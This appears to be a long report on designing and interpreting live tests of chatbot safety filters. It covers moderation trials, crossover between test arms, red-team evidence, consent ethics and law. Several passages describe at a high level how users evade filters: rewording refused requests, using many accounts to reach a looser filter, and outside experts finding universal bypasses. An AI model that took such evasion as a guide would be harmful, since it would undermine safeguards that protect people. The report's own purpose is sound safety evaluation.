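Hiding a comment had no clear effect on the user who wrote it, perhaps because Facebook didn't tell them about it. But comparing hidden comments with deleted ones can't isolate the effect of the warning, because Facebook hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, so the deleted comments were also more extreme. As at Twitter, the company's own systems decided what counted as a violation. A user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would therefore appear to have reformed.

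### Hiding offensive posts from readers

Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, has tested filters that hide offensive content without telling the people who posted it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyzes two randomized trials with 100,000 users each, half of them in the filtered group.

In the first trial, in 2022, the filter hid a comment only after a user had reported it and a classifier had scored it above a threshold. Many people had seen the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored content almost as soon as it appeared. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and the published averages imply that views of offensive comments fell by about 70%. The researchers followed users for 30 days in the first trial and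 60 in the second, and found no significant change in how often they visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive material they wrote.

There is strong evidence that the filter didn't drive many people away. The published figures for the second trial imply a 95% interval from 2.6% fewer visits to 1.1% more. The evidence on offensive posting is much weaker because few people posted anything offensive. The margin of error was roughly a third of the average in both trials, so neither could have detected a 6% fall like Twitter's.

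Grüning and Katsaros also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. The results favored no effect, but they came from samples of only 1,000 users. In the second trial, the same method favored no effect on views of offensive comments, even though those views had fallen by 70%. Since the method missed a change that large, it can't rule out smaller ones.

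Yale University's ethics board approved both studies, but the approvals are dated nine to ten months after the filters went live. The board presumably reviewed the analysis of Nextdoor's data and not the decision to enroll users.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding toxic posts changed users' behavior, in an experiment that didn't depend on a platform's cooperation. The researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from 391 of them, chosen at random, and continued to do so for six weeks.

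These people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (interval 0.5 to 2.1), a fall of 9%, and Facebook offered them 27% fewer advertisements. Their time on Twitter did not clearly change, but they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites (interval 0.2 to 3.4). Their own posts on Twitter became about 25% less toxic (interval 10% to 41%), with a similar fall on Facebook. The effect on engagement was stable over the six weeks, but the experiment doesn't show what happened after the hiding stopped.

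The confidence intervals may be too narrow. When the researchers grouped the data by person, to account for the similarity between one person's days, the fall in their overall measure of engagement was significant only at the 10% level. The fall in toxicity was less sensitive to this change. The ethics boards of the University of Chicago and Columbia University approved the experiment. Participants agreed to data collection, but the researchers deliberately left toxicity out of the study description so that it wouldn't affect who joined.

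The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The extension hid 6.6% of the content that the platforms would have shown, or about one item in 15. Nextdoor's second filter removed only about one item in 1,000, because very little of what people saw there scored above its threshold. Most users would hardly have noticed the change, even though it cut offensive posts by 95%. Similarly, a chatbot filter that affects one conversation in 1,000 could leave average use unchanged even if the people it blocks are furious.

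A later trial used a similar extension to measure whether hiding toxic posts helped the people it was meant to protect. The trial enrolled 1,394 users of Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse in the group with toxic posts hidden (interval about 0.05 to 0.25). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated at twelve weeks.

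For the trial's control group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. This group's mental health did not get worse, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic posts rather than the disruption of the feed. The researchers think people felt lonelier because toxic posts are often part of conversations among friends and political allies.

One trial isn't enough to establish such a surprising result, especially since the analysis includes only 664 of the people enrolled, though the researchers found no sign that the filter influenced who dropped out. Columbia's ethics board approved the work. If the finding is right, a company that measured only exposure to toxic posts would have counted this filter as a success.

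### What carries over to chatbots?

Twitter could measure a 6% improvement because offensive replies were common among the people it enrolled. The control group sent about 22 million replies, of which 680,000 were offensive. The same number of ChatGPT answers would include only about 800 that gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, at the rate OpenAI's researchers measured. Detecting a 6.4% fall in such answers would take about 100 million ChatGPT answers in each group.

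Social platforms also have more ways to observe harm than chatbot companies, which usually can't observe the people their users harm. On a social platform, the victim is often another user, who can report the post or reply to it, and researchers can label public posts long afterwards. In the Twitter experiment, 2.9% of the replies to prompted users' messages were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group (p = 0.02), so the researchers could measure some of the benefit to other people.

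Experiments on chatbots should have less interference between arms than experiments on social media, because most chatbot users talk to the system alone. People on social media affect one another, so a filter given to one arm can change what happens in the other. If a prompted Twitter user stays polite, someone in the control group may have less reason to be rude, which would make the prompt look less effective than it is.

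The Facebook deletions and Reddit's rules blocked something the user had written, so they are more relevant to refusals than the trials that hid other people's posts. Facebook users wrote less in the week after a deletion, and Reddit users submitted fewer posts. Twitter's prompt did not reduce the total number of replies, perhaps because users could ignore it. A chatbot could try a similar prompt when someone asks for an insult or a crude joke, but it can't let people click past a warning to get help with a pathogen.

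The contrast between Facebook's two actions suggests that people may not change their behavior if they don't know a filter has acted. If a chatbot silently sends a request to a weaker model, the user may learn nothing from it, but a visible refusal may discourage them from asking again or teach them to disguise the request. *RAW* found that users who continue after a refusal often reword the request, so a chatbot experiment should count successful second attempts as well as blocked first ones.

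In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots as a moderation treatment. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite people whose comments had been removed as toxic. About 12% responded, and 893 took part. The researchers assigned participants to a control group or to one of five chatbots, which used methods such as storytelling and appeals to community norms.

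Some of the conversations went well, and 21% of participants reflected on their own behavior to some extent. But over the following month, the treated group's toxic behavior did not differ significantly from the control group's. A judge model given only the transcripts might have rated the intervention much more favorably. A university ethics board approved the trial and the participants consented, but volunteers may differ from the many people who ignored the invitation.

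This gap between a good conversation and a good outcome is especially important for the crisis messages that chatbots show to people who may be suicidal. No AI company appears to have published a randomized test of these messages in its own chatbot. In a large clinical trial that did not involve a general-purpose chatbot, an automated message correcting misconceptions about crisis services was associated with a 23% increase in use of those services. A chatbot company could compare two wordings in the same way, as long as both offered help. It would need to find out whether people contacted a service, because someone who closes the chat after seeing a hotline number may have called it or given up.

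## Which harms can a live test not measure?

A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but some errors in a filter test have other causes. People who want harmful answers may use both arms of the test. Some harms appear after the test ends or happen to people the company never hears about, and the worst harms may be too rare to occur during any test.

### When misuse crosses between the arms

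*Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) defines interference as one unit's treatment affecting another unit's outcome. This should be less common among chatbot users than on social media, but people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for the weaker filter and share what they learn.

An account is a poor stand-in for a person, because someone with several accounts will probably have some in each arm. If the company splits accounts evenly at random, a person with five has a 97% chance of having at least one in the arm with the looser filter. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and a company copying Claude's abilities that redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new model's release. Few people seeking harmful answers will have such resources.

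People assigned to the looser filter can also share an answer, or a method of getting one, with people assigned to the stricter filter. The looser filter's weakness then affects both groups.

Suppose the looser filter lets through 10 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations and the stricter one lets through 5. The table shows what happens if 30% of the intended misuse in the stricter arm moves to the looser filter.

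| Crossover and method of counting | Looser arm | Stricter arm | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossover | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% crosses over, harm counted by person | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 30% crosses over, harm counted by account | 13 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

In the second row, the company links each person's accounts and counts any harmful answer in the arm it first assigned that person to. The stricter arm's rate becomes 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10, or 6.5, so the measured effect is 3.5 instead of 5, or 70% of the true effect. The required sample roughly doubles (1/0.49) because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about medical trials.

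In the third row, the company can't link accounts. The harmful answers that people get after switching count against the looser arm, so the stricter filter seems to prevent almost twice as much harm as it does.

Crossover of 30% is plausible. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found 23 mental health trials that had measured what share of the control group received the treatment. The median was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. Those patients mostly weren't trying to get into the other group. In advertising, *People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) estimated that experiments that randomized browser cookies understated the effect on a person by a factor of about three. The cookie experiments also needed two to three times as many people as experiments that randomized people.

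Crossover is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority test because it can make an unsafe filter pass. Suppose a looser filter adds 6 harmful answers per 100,000 and the allowed margin is 5. If 30% of people cross over, the measured increase is 4.2, and the filter would pass a large enough test.

A company can look for interference during a gradual rollout. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a test that uses data from the successive stages, without assuming how users affect each other. With 5% of accounts in the looser arm, a person with five accounts has a 23% chance of having at least one in that arm, compared with 97% at an even split. If many people use accounts in both arms, the measured effect should change as the looser arm grows. For a rare harm, though, the early stages will probably contain too few harmful answers to show this change.

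Even a test without crossover can't show how people will respond once everyone has the stricter filter. People who gave up during the test because another chatbot was easier to get around may try harder if that chatbot becomes stricter too.

### Assigning whole organizations, regions or weeks

A company can reduce crossover by giving the same filter to everyone who is likely to share accounts or advice, such as all of one customer's employees or all the users in one region. It can also alternate the filters over time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how companies switch a whole city between two versions. Neither approach prevents people from using an evasion method that someone has posted publicly, and a method found in a week with the looser filter may still work the following week under the stricter one.

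Group assignment also greatly reduces statistical power, because people in the same organization or week tend to have similar outcomes. The design effect for conversations by one user applies here too. If each organization has 10,000 conversations and the correlation between any two of them is only 0.001, the design effect is about 11. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 harmful answers per 100,000 then requires 5.2 million conversations per arm, from about 520 organizations, instead of 471,000. Even with unlimited conversations from each organization, the company would need more than 470 organizations per arm.

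Differences in customer size make this worse, because one huge customer can dominate an arm. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace that assigns versions by area and time period. Influences shared by everyone in the same area and period cause only 20% of the variation, but these groups vary widely in size. The experiment needs 14 times as much data as one that randomizes individuals.

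Accepting some crossover is often better than randomizing groups. *Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021) shows that trials that randomize individuals can tolerate a lot of crossover before they need more data than trials that randomize groups. With a design effect of 11, the break-even point is about 70% crossover. Group assignment can also bias the result in either direction if people join after the assignment, as they might if word spread that one region had a lenient filter, whereas one-way crossover makes the effect look smaller, as long as the company counts harm by person.

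For most filter tests, I think the company should randomize users, link accounts as well as it can and treat the measured difference as a minimum. Randomizing groups makes more sense when their members share a product, as colleagues do.

### Harms that appear late or outside the logs

Online experiments typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. A person who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, or whose illness slowly worsens, may show no clear change in that time.

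A short test can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from its ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare, but named changes to content quality as an exception. Safety filters may be another, since they also remove things that some people want in the moment. These results are about activity, though, and harm may not follow the same pattern.

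Facebook's experiment was a long-running holdout, in which a company keeps a small random group on a different version for months or years. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies learn nothing from most long holdouts. It recommends them only when the company has good reason to expect people's behavior to change over time. Dependence is such a reason, but a long holdout may leave people with the weaker filter for months or years, and it gives them more time to cross over to the other version.

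A holdout alone only extends the record of what people do in the product, so the company has to ask them how they are doing outside it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study of 981 people mentioned earlier. The participants had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and an ethics board approved the study. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

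After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found slightly less loneliness and dependence in the voice groups than in the text group. This adjustment weakens the evidence because the assigned version affected how long people talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the more expressive voice. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and four weeks may be too short for some effects to appear.

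The study still measured things that clicks and return visits could not, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI considered it too small and not rigorously designed. One of its ideas was to suggest a break during very long sessions. This was set aside until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

A company could add similar questionnaires to a filter test by inviting random users from each arm and asking those who consent the same questions at the start and six months later. Detecting a very small difference, 0.05 standard deviations, would take about 6,300 responses per arm. The company should check that response rates are equal in both arms, because users annoyed by refusals may ignore the invitation.

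Questionnaires work better for loneliness than for rare illness. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would be expected to include fewer than one such user. People in a severe crisis may also be the least likely to complete a questionnaire.

Questionnaires also miss injuries to people outside the test, such as a cyclist hit by a driver who got bad advice about medication. The company can count how often each filter allows such advice, but it would need other evidence to estimate how many injuries the advice causes.

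### Harms too rare to occur during the test

Suppose one filter allows a chatbot to contribute to a mass-casualty attack once in every billion conversations, and a stricter filter halves that rate. In a test with 10 million conversations per arm, the chance of seeing no attack is 99.0% with the first filter and 99.5% with the second. Seeing no attack in either arm is therefore almost no evidence about which filter is safer. By the rule of three, it would be compatible with a rate up to 300 times the first filter's true rate. The test could show a difference only if at least one attack occurred.

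Companies therefore use red teams to judge these filters instead of waiting for a rare event. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failed attack should change someone's opinion of a filter. If a red team would break a weak filter 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, its failure divides the odds that the filter is weak by nine. If one test prompt in 1,000 succeeded against the weak filter and one in 2,000 against the strong one, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless results to provide as much evidence.

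If the team would also break a strong filter 85% of the time, its failure to break the tested filter is much weaker evidence, lowering the odds that the filter is weak by only a third. A company should therefore have the same team attack a filter known to be weak, to see how often the team succeeds. The company should also count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes thousands of requests, because each request builds on the last.

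Live traffic is still useful for estimating false alarms, which is how Cunningham and colleagues used it for Anthropic's weapons filter.

One objection to red-team results is that they measure the testers' skill and effort, not the risk to the public. A team with more time or a larger reward will usually find more weaknesses in the same filter. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that differences in attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer. A success rate also doesn't measure how many people want to cause harm or how hard they would try.

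*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a red team's effort as evidence about risk. The company records how long each tester takes to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests. If the testers are more skilled than the amateurs the company is worried about, and equally well equipped and motivated, those amateurs should on average need at least as long. The company then combines these times with expert estimates of how long people would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed. For example, if 200 people would spend 10 hours trying but only 5 would spend 200 hours, a filter that raises the time needed from 10 hours to 200 stops all but 5 of them.

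I think this answers the objection well for amateurs, although the final estimate is only as accurate as the experts' guesses about how many people would persist. The limit doesn't apply to attackers who are more capable than the testers. In Anthropic's paid testing of its two-stage cascade, nobody found a single method that got answers to all the questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside that program found methods that worked across the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort. The limit can also go out of date as people share new methods, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue after release and that the company fix the filter or restrict access before the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

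## Must users be asked or told?

A US company that tests a safety filter on its own users, with its own money, generally does not need their consent under federal research rules. A university team running the same test would usually need their consent or a waiver from an ethics board. The law does not settle whether the company should follow researchers' professional norms anyway, or whether its users expect to take part in experiments. Lawyers, ethicists and companies debated these issues in 2014 in relation to social media, and most of their arguments apply to chatbots with little change.

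### The rules for research on people

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 after abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Researchers in that study denied poor Black men an effective treatment for syphilis. The US Department of Health and Human Services provides the full text on its page *Read the Belmont Report*. The report's first principle, respect for persons, means letting people make their own choices and protecting those who are less able to. The second, beneficence, means avoiding harm and increasing benefits, and the third, justice, means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

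Informed consent follows from respect for persons. It requires that people have enough information, understand it, and agree freely. For a filter test, the company would have to explain that it was comparing two filters, make clear what could go wrong under each, and let people decline without losing access to the chatbot.

The commission distinguished a doctor's practice, which aims solely to help a particular patient, from research, which tests a hypothesis and adds to general knowledge. Trying something new doesn't count as research by itself, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to go through formal research early. A filter test fits neither category well. The company is testing a hypothesis, but it may only want to know which threshold to use next month. The commission was thinking mainly of medicine and psychology, and it expressly declined to make policy for social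 experiments.

The Common Rule is the set of federal regulations that put these principles into practice. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the version for the department's own research, defines a human subject broadly enough to include chatbot users, because it counts any manipulation of a person's environment for research purposes as an intervention. But the rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, which excludes most company experiments. An internal test may also fall outside the rule's definition of research, which requires an investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". That would be harder to argue for a company that planned from the start to publish its results.

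Where the rule does apply, researchers must tell people the purpose of the study, how long it will last, what will happen, the foreseeable risks and the expected benefits. They must also say whom to contact and explain that anyone can refuse or quit without penalty. An ethics board, called an institutional review board or IRB, can waive consent if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
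2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research without the identifiers.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive more information afterwards.

Minimal risk means risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A test that made a chatbot slightly more reluctant to write insults would probably qualify. A test of how it answers people who mention suicide might not, since a bad answer could seriously harm a few of them. The regulations also have separate provisions on parents' permission for research with children, which matter for any chatbot that teenagers use.

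User consent also cannot cover harm to people outside the experiment. The first condition concerns risk to the subjects, and the victim of a scam that a chatbot helped to write is not a subject. Even a fully informed user could not consent on the victim's behalf.

### Facebook's hidden posts and OkCupid's false scores

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the ranked lists of friends' posts. One researcher from Facebook and two from Cornell University wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who are not interacting directly (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

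Facebook ran two parallel experiments, one hiding some posts with positive words and the other hiding some with negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the person's user number. Hidden posts still appeared on the friend's own page. Each experiment had its own control group, which lost a comparable share of posts at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained positive words, hiding 10% of those removed about 4.7% of a person's feed, so the matching control lost 4.7% of all posts. Software counted the words, so the researchers never read the posts.

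When Facebook hid positive posts, people's use of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every 1,000 they wrote, and their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so the largest effect was roughly one missing positive word for every five or six people. None of the effects exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers argued in their paper that even a tiny effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Word counts are weak evidence about mood because people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different.

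The paper stated that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy and that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to the policy. Critics pointed out that the policy in force during the experiment did not contain the word "research".

The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He explained that Cornell's ethics board had decided the project fell outside its program because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, was not required to, and the rule did not stop the Cornell researchers from using data that Facebook had collected. Verma did not retract the paper, but he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining consent and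 letting people opt out.

The public complaint about Facebook's experiment was mainly about permission. The anger looks out of proportion to the effect, which was one missing word per five people, but Facebook did not know how small the effect would be when it began.

That same month, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid answered the critics by listing his own company's experiments. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) described a test of the site's match percentage, which predicts how well two people will get on. OkCupid told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. These users sent more first messages, and more of them went on to exchange four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation. OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad ones. It gave everyone the correct figures after the test.

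Rudder argued in his defense that nobody knows how to build a website well, that most ideas are bad, and that experiments show which ones work. He wrote that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. PressThink's *Listener's guide to Christian Rudder explaining why OkCupid experimented with unwitting users* (2014) reproduces an exchange in which a radio journalist asked whether he had thought of hiring an ethicist. He replied, "To wring his hands all day for a hundred thousand dollars a year?"

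Rudder is right that such tests are routine, but that justifies testing in general, not OkCupid's false scores. Facebook changed a ranking that it was constantly adjusting anyway, whereas OkCupid lied to people about what they had come to the site to learn. OkCupid also hid the text of some profiles to see whether people rated them differently, but that didn't mislead anyone in the same way.

Comparing two refusal thresholds in a filter test involves no deception as long as the refusal message is true. The test would be more like the match scores if the operator falsely blamed refusals in one arm on a technical fault, or presented a weaker model's answer as the stronger model's.

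### Is clicking "agree" a form of consent?

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that academics would typically have needed informed consent and an ethics board's approval for experiments like Facebook's and OkCupid's, and that the two companies and the academics working with Facebook had neither. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) makes the same point about consent by comparing the Common Rule's requirements for informed consent with the terms people accept when they sign up. Blanket terms of use do not describe a particular study's purpose, length or risks, and they offer no way to refuse the study and keep using the product.

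Terms of service can even be unenforceable as ordinary contracts. A discussion attached to The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* cites *Cullinane v. Uber* (2018) as an example of courts refusing to enforce terms that a company did not display prominently enough. It suggests that courts should examine terms more closely when a company uses them to ask more of its users.

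Grimmelmann's most urgent worry is "IRB laundering", in which a university hands enough of a study to an unregulated company that nobody has to review it or obtain consent. Something close to this could easily happen with AI filters, because companies have the users that university researchers want to study. In the Nextdoor trials described earlier, Yale's approvals came months after the filters went live. Reviewing an analysis at that stage may protect people's data, but it can't change what the company has already done to them.

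Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Henry also argued that a 2002 Maryland law already required companies to obtain consent. MediaPost reported that they wrote to the state's attorney general accusing Facebook and OkCupid of "blatant violation". Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that this reading would put basic experiments in all sorts of industries at risk of breaking the law. This is a strong practical objection, but an inconvenient result doesn't prove that a law means something else. The objection also does little to weaken the narrower claim that agreeing to terms of service is not informed consent in the research sense.

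### Is a test worse than a change for everyone?

Suppose a chief executive suspects that employees would save more for retirement if they knew what colleagues of the same age were saving. She could tell everyone or no one, and few people would object either way. If she tells only half the staff to find out whether it works, some people will accuse her of experimenting on her employees.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people are wrong to be more suspicious of assigning users at random to one of two conditions than of imposing one of them, untested, on everybody. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, named this reaction the "A/B illusion". The untested change also exposes people to unknown effects without their consent, and nobody learns what those effects were.

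The same argument applies to refusal thresholds. A company can lower its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for every user without asking anyone. If either setting would be acceptable for everyone, it is hard to see why giving each to half the users should require special permission. Kohavi, Tang and Xu offer a similar rule of thumb in their textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020): an organization willing to release a change to everyone without an experiment should be able to run an experiment on it first.

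In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) limits her claim to low-risk tests that measure how a company's practices affect the people subject to them. She excludes tests meant to satisfy unrelated scientific curiosity or to find ways to extract more money from users. She also requires that asking for consent would ruin the data, since convenience is not a good enough reason to skip it. Sometimes she would prefer that a company neither test a practice nor roll it out. For example, if Facebook were trying to swing an election, she would want it to stop rather than measure its success.

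The law professor Ryan Calo asked how anyone could tell good tests from bad ones if people aren't notified, since companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of them. Meyer's answer is to judge a test by its purpose and risk. She has repeatedly supported having a group review tests in advance and telling people afterwards, and she thinks Facebook and Cornell should have done both. Her position is closer to her critics' than the dispute suggests. They mainly disagree about how suspicious we should be of tests run without individual consent.

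Her argument that a test is no worse than an untested rollout gives no reason to keep either secret. If a company normally announces permanent changes to its filter, the same reasoning suggests that it should announce tests of those changes too, at least in general terms.

Polonioli and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, propose principles for companies and a list of questions for staff to consider before a test. They doubt that any single mechanism would make companies comply. Rudder's remark about ethicists suggests why, since a list of questions helps only if staff are willing to ask them.

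### Do people dislike experiments, or what they contain?

Meyer's illusion is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers could test it. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants on subjects that included medicine and teachers' pay. In most of them, one group rated policy A, another rated policy B, and a third rated an experiment that randomly assigned people to A or B. People often approved of imposing either policy on everyone but disapproved of the experiment.

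In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. He can print the reminders on posters, print them on badges, or run an experiment in which some doctors get posters and others get badges.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a simpler explanation for most of the results. In a trial that gives people either a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts, 30% of people might be unable to have dairy and a different 30% unable to have peanuts. Each dessert is then a problem for 30%, but the trial is a problem for 60%, because any of them could be given the dessert they can't have. The trial can therefore be the least popular option even if nobody dislikes experiments.

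The right comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. Because each participant had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how people would rate their less-liked policy. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original ratings. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less acceptable policy 3.44, so the aversion to the experiment disappeared.

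They objected to the other two scenarios for different reasons. In one, the hospital director appears to withhold a cheap, potentially life-saving reminder only in the experimental version. In the other, a doctor compares two blood-pressure drugs, and only the experiment makes him seem unsure how to treat his patients and perhaps guilty of running an illegal trial. Meyer and colleagues did not accept that their analysis had a problem. They described the reanalysis as an additional exercise that reached a different conclusion by combining new and old data.

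*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five preregistered studies in which the same people judged both policies and the experiment comparing them. Researchers therefore didn't have to guess whether people who objected to the experiment also disliked one of the policies. Some people objected to experiments even when they approved of the policies being tested. The design doesn't address the concern that describing an experiment also tells people something new about whoever is running it.

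Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis later reproduced the original effect when they repeated one of the studies directly. But after six further versions with different wording and measures, they concluded that the effect was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that these versions changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures did show the aversion. They also suspected that long descriptions of several hospitals had tired the participants.

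Some people probably dislike experiments as such, but the effect depends heavily on how researchers describe the experiments. For a filter test, objections to the filters themselves may matter more. Suppose 20% of users, perhaps parents, object to a looser filter, and a different 20%, perhaps novelists, object to a stricter one. Then 40% have a reason to object to a test that compares the two. A company could therefore expect complaints even if every user were comfortable with randomization.

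All these studies measure reactions to written scenarios. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo surveyed people in 2014 about a real case, the Facebook experiment. Of those who had already heard of it, 57% said they would not want someone they cared about to take part. The survey took place at the height of the scandal, so it may be a poor guide to how people feel about routine tests.

### European and American law

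The European Union requires consent for some live tests of AI. As adopted in 2024, Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act cover real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before the systems go on the market. The developer must get the authorities' approval for a testing plan and, with narrow exceptions, the informed consent of each participant, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six.

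Most chatbot experiments fall outside these articles. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it about medicine or the law, and a company that adjusts the filter on a product already on sale isn't testing it before launch. That could change if a company sold the same chatbot specifically for a purpose such as grading students.

Data protection law applies more widely, because a filter test nearly always involves personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company doesn't always need consent to process such data. It may be able to rely on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in making its product safer, but it must tell people what it uses their data for. People have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest. Information about health, religion or sex life has stronger protection, so a company can more easily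 justify counting how often each filter acts than labeling individual users' conversations about suicide.

The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019, 2021 and 2023, would have gone much further than existing federal law. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from sorting people into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without their informed consent, and required an independent board to review such experiments. Comparing how many users return after a refusal would probably have counted as a behavioral experiment. None of the three versions became law.

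A company may be free to test its filter without asking users, but it can still break general consumer law by misleading people about what they are using or paying for.

### When users find out for themselves

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router that switched some ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and users discovered the test before the company explained it. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT did not notify people when it switched. Users identified a stricter model called gpt-5-chat-safety, and one user's technical analysis found that the router often sent it even harmless messages if they were emotional or personal, or if they asked about the chatbot's persona or awareness. A second model appeared to handle requests that might be illegal.

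OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would route conversations showing acute distress, but the router covered sensitive and emotional topics more broadly. In the statement Willison reproduced, Nick Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is weak disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask.

Paying customers were especially angry. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the router off or easily tell when it was acting. Some felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

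Turley wrote that OpenAI was "testing" the router but did not say that it had assigned users at random, so this may have been a gradual rollout rather than an A/B test. If it was an A/B test, the secrecy would have affected the result. Users who had discovered the hidden model would have rated it partly on their anger at the concealment, and some would have sent emotional messages just to see what triggered the router. A company that hides a test to avoid biasing its data therefore risks getting worse data than if it had announced the test.

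A pricing test at Anthropic in April 2026 caused a similar loss of trust. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, noticed that the company's pricing page no longer included Claude Code in the $20 monthly plan, and that the cheapest plan still listing it was $100. Anthropic's head of growth then wrote that this was a test on about 2% of new individual subscribers.

But the public page had shown the new terms to everyone. Anthropic restored the page within hours and called the change to it a mistake, though the test itself may have continued. Willison, who teaches people to use the product, wrote that the episode shook his trust in the company's openness about prices. He suspected that a culture of testing encourages companies to try even bad ideas in case the results surprise them.

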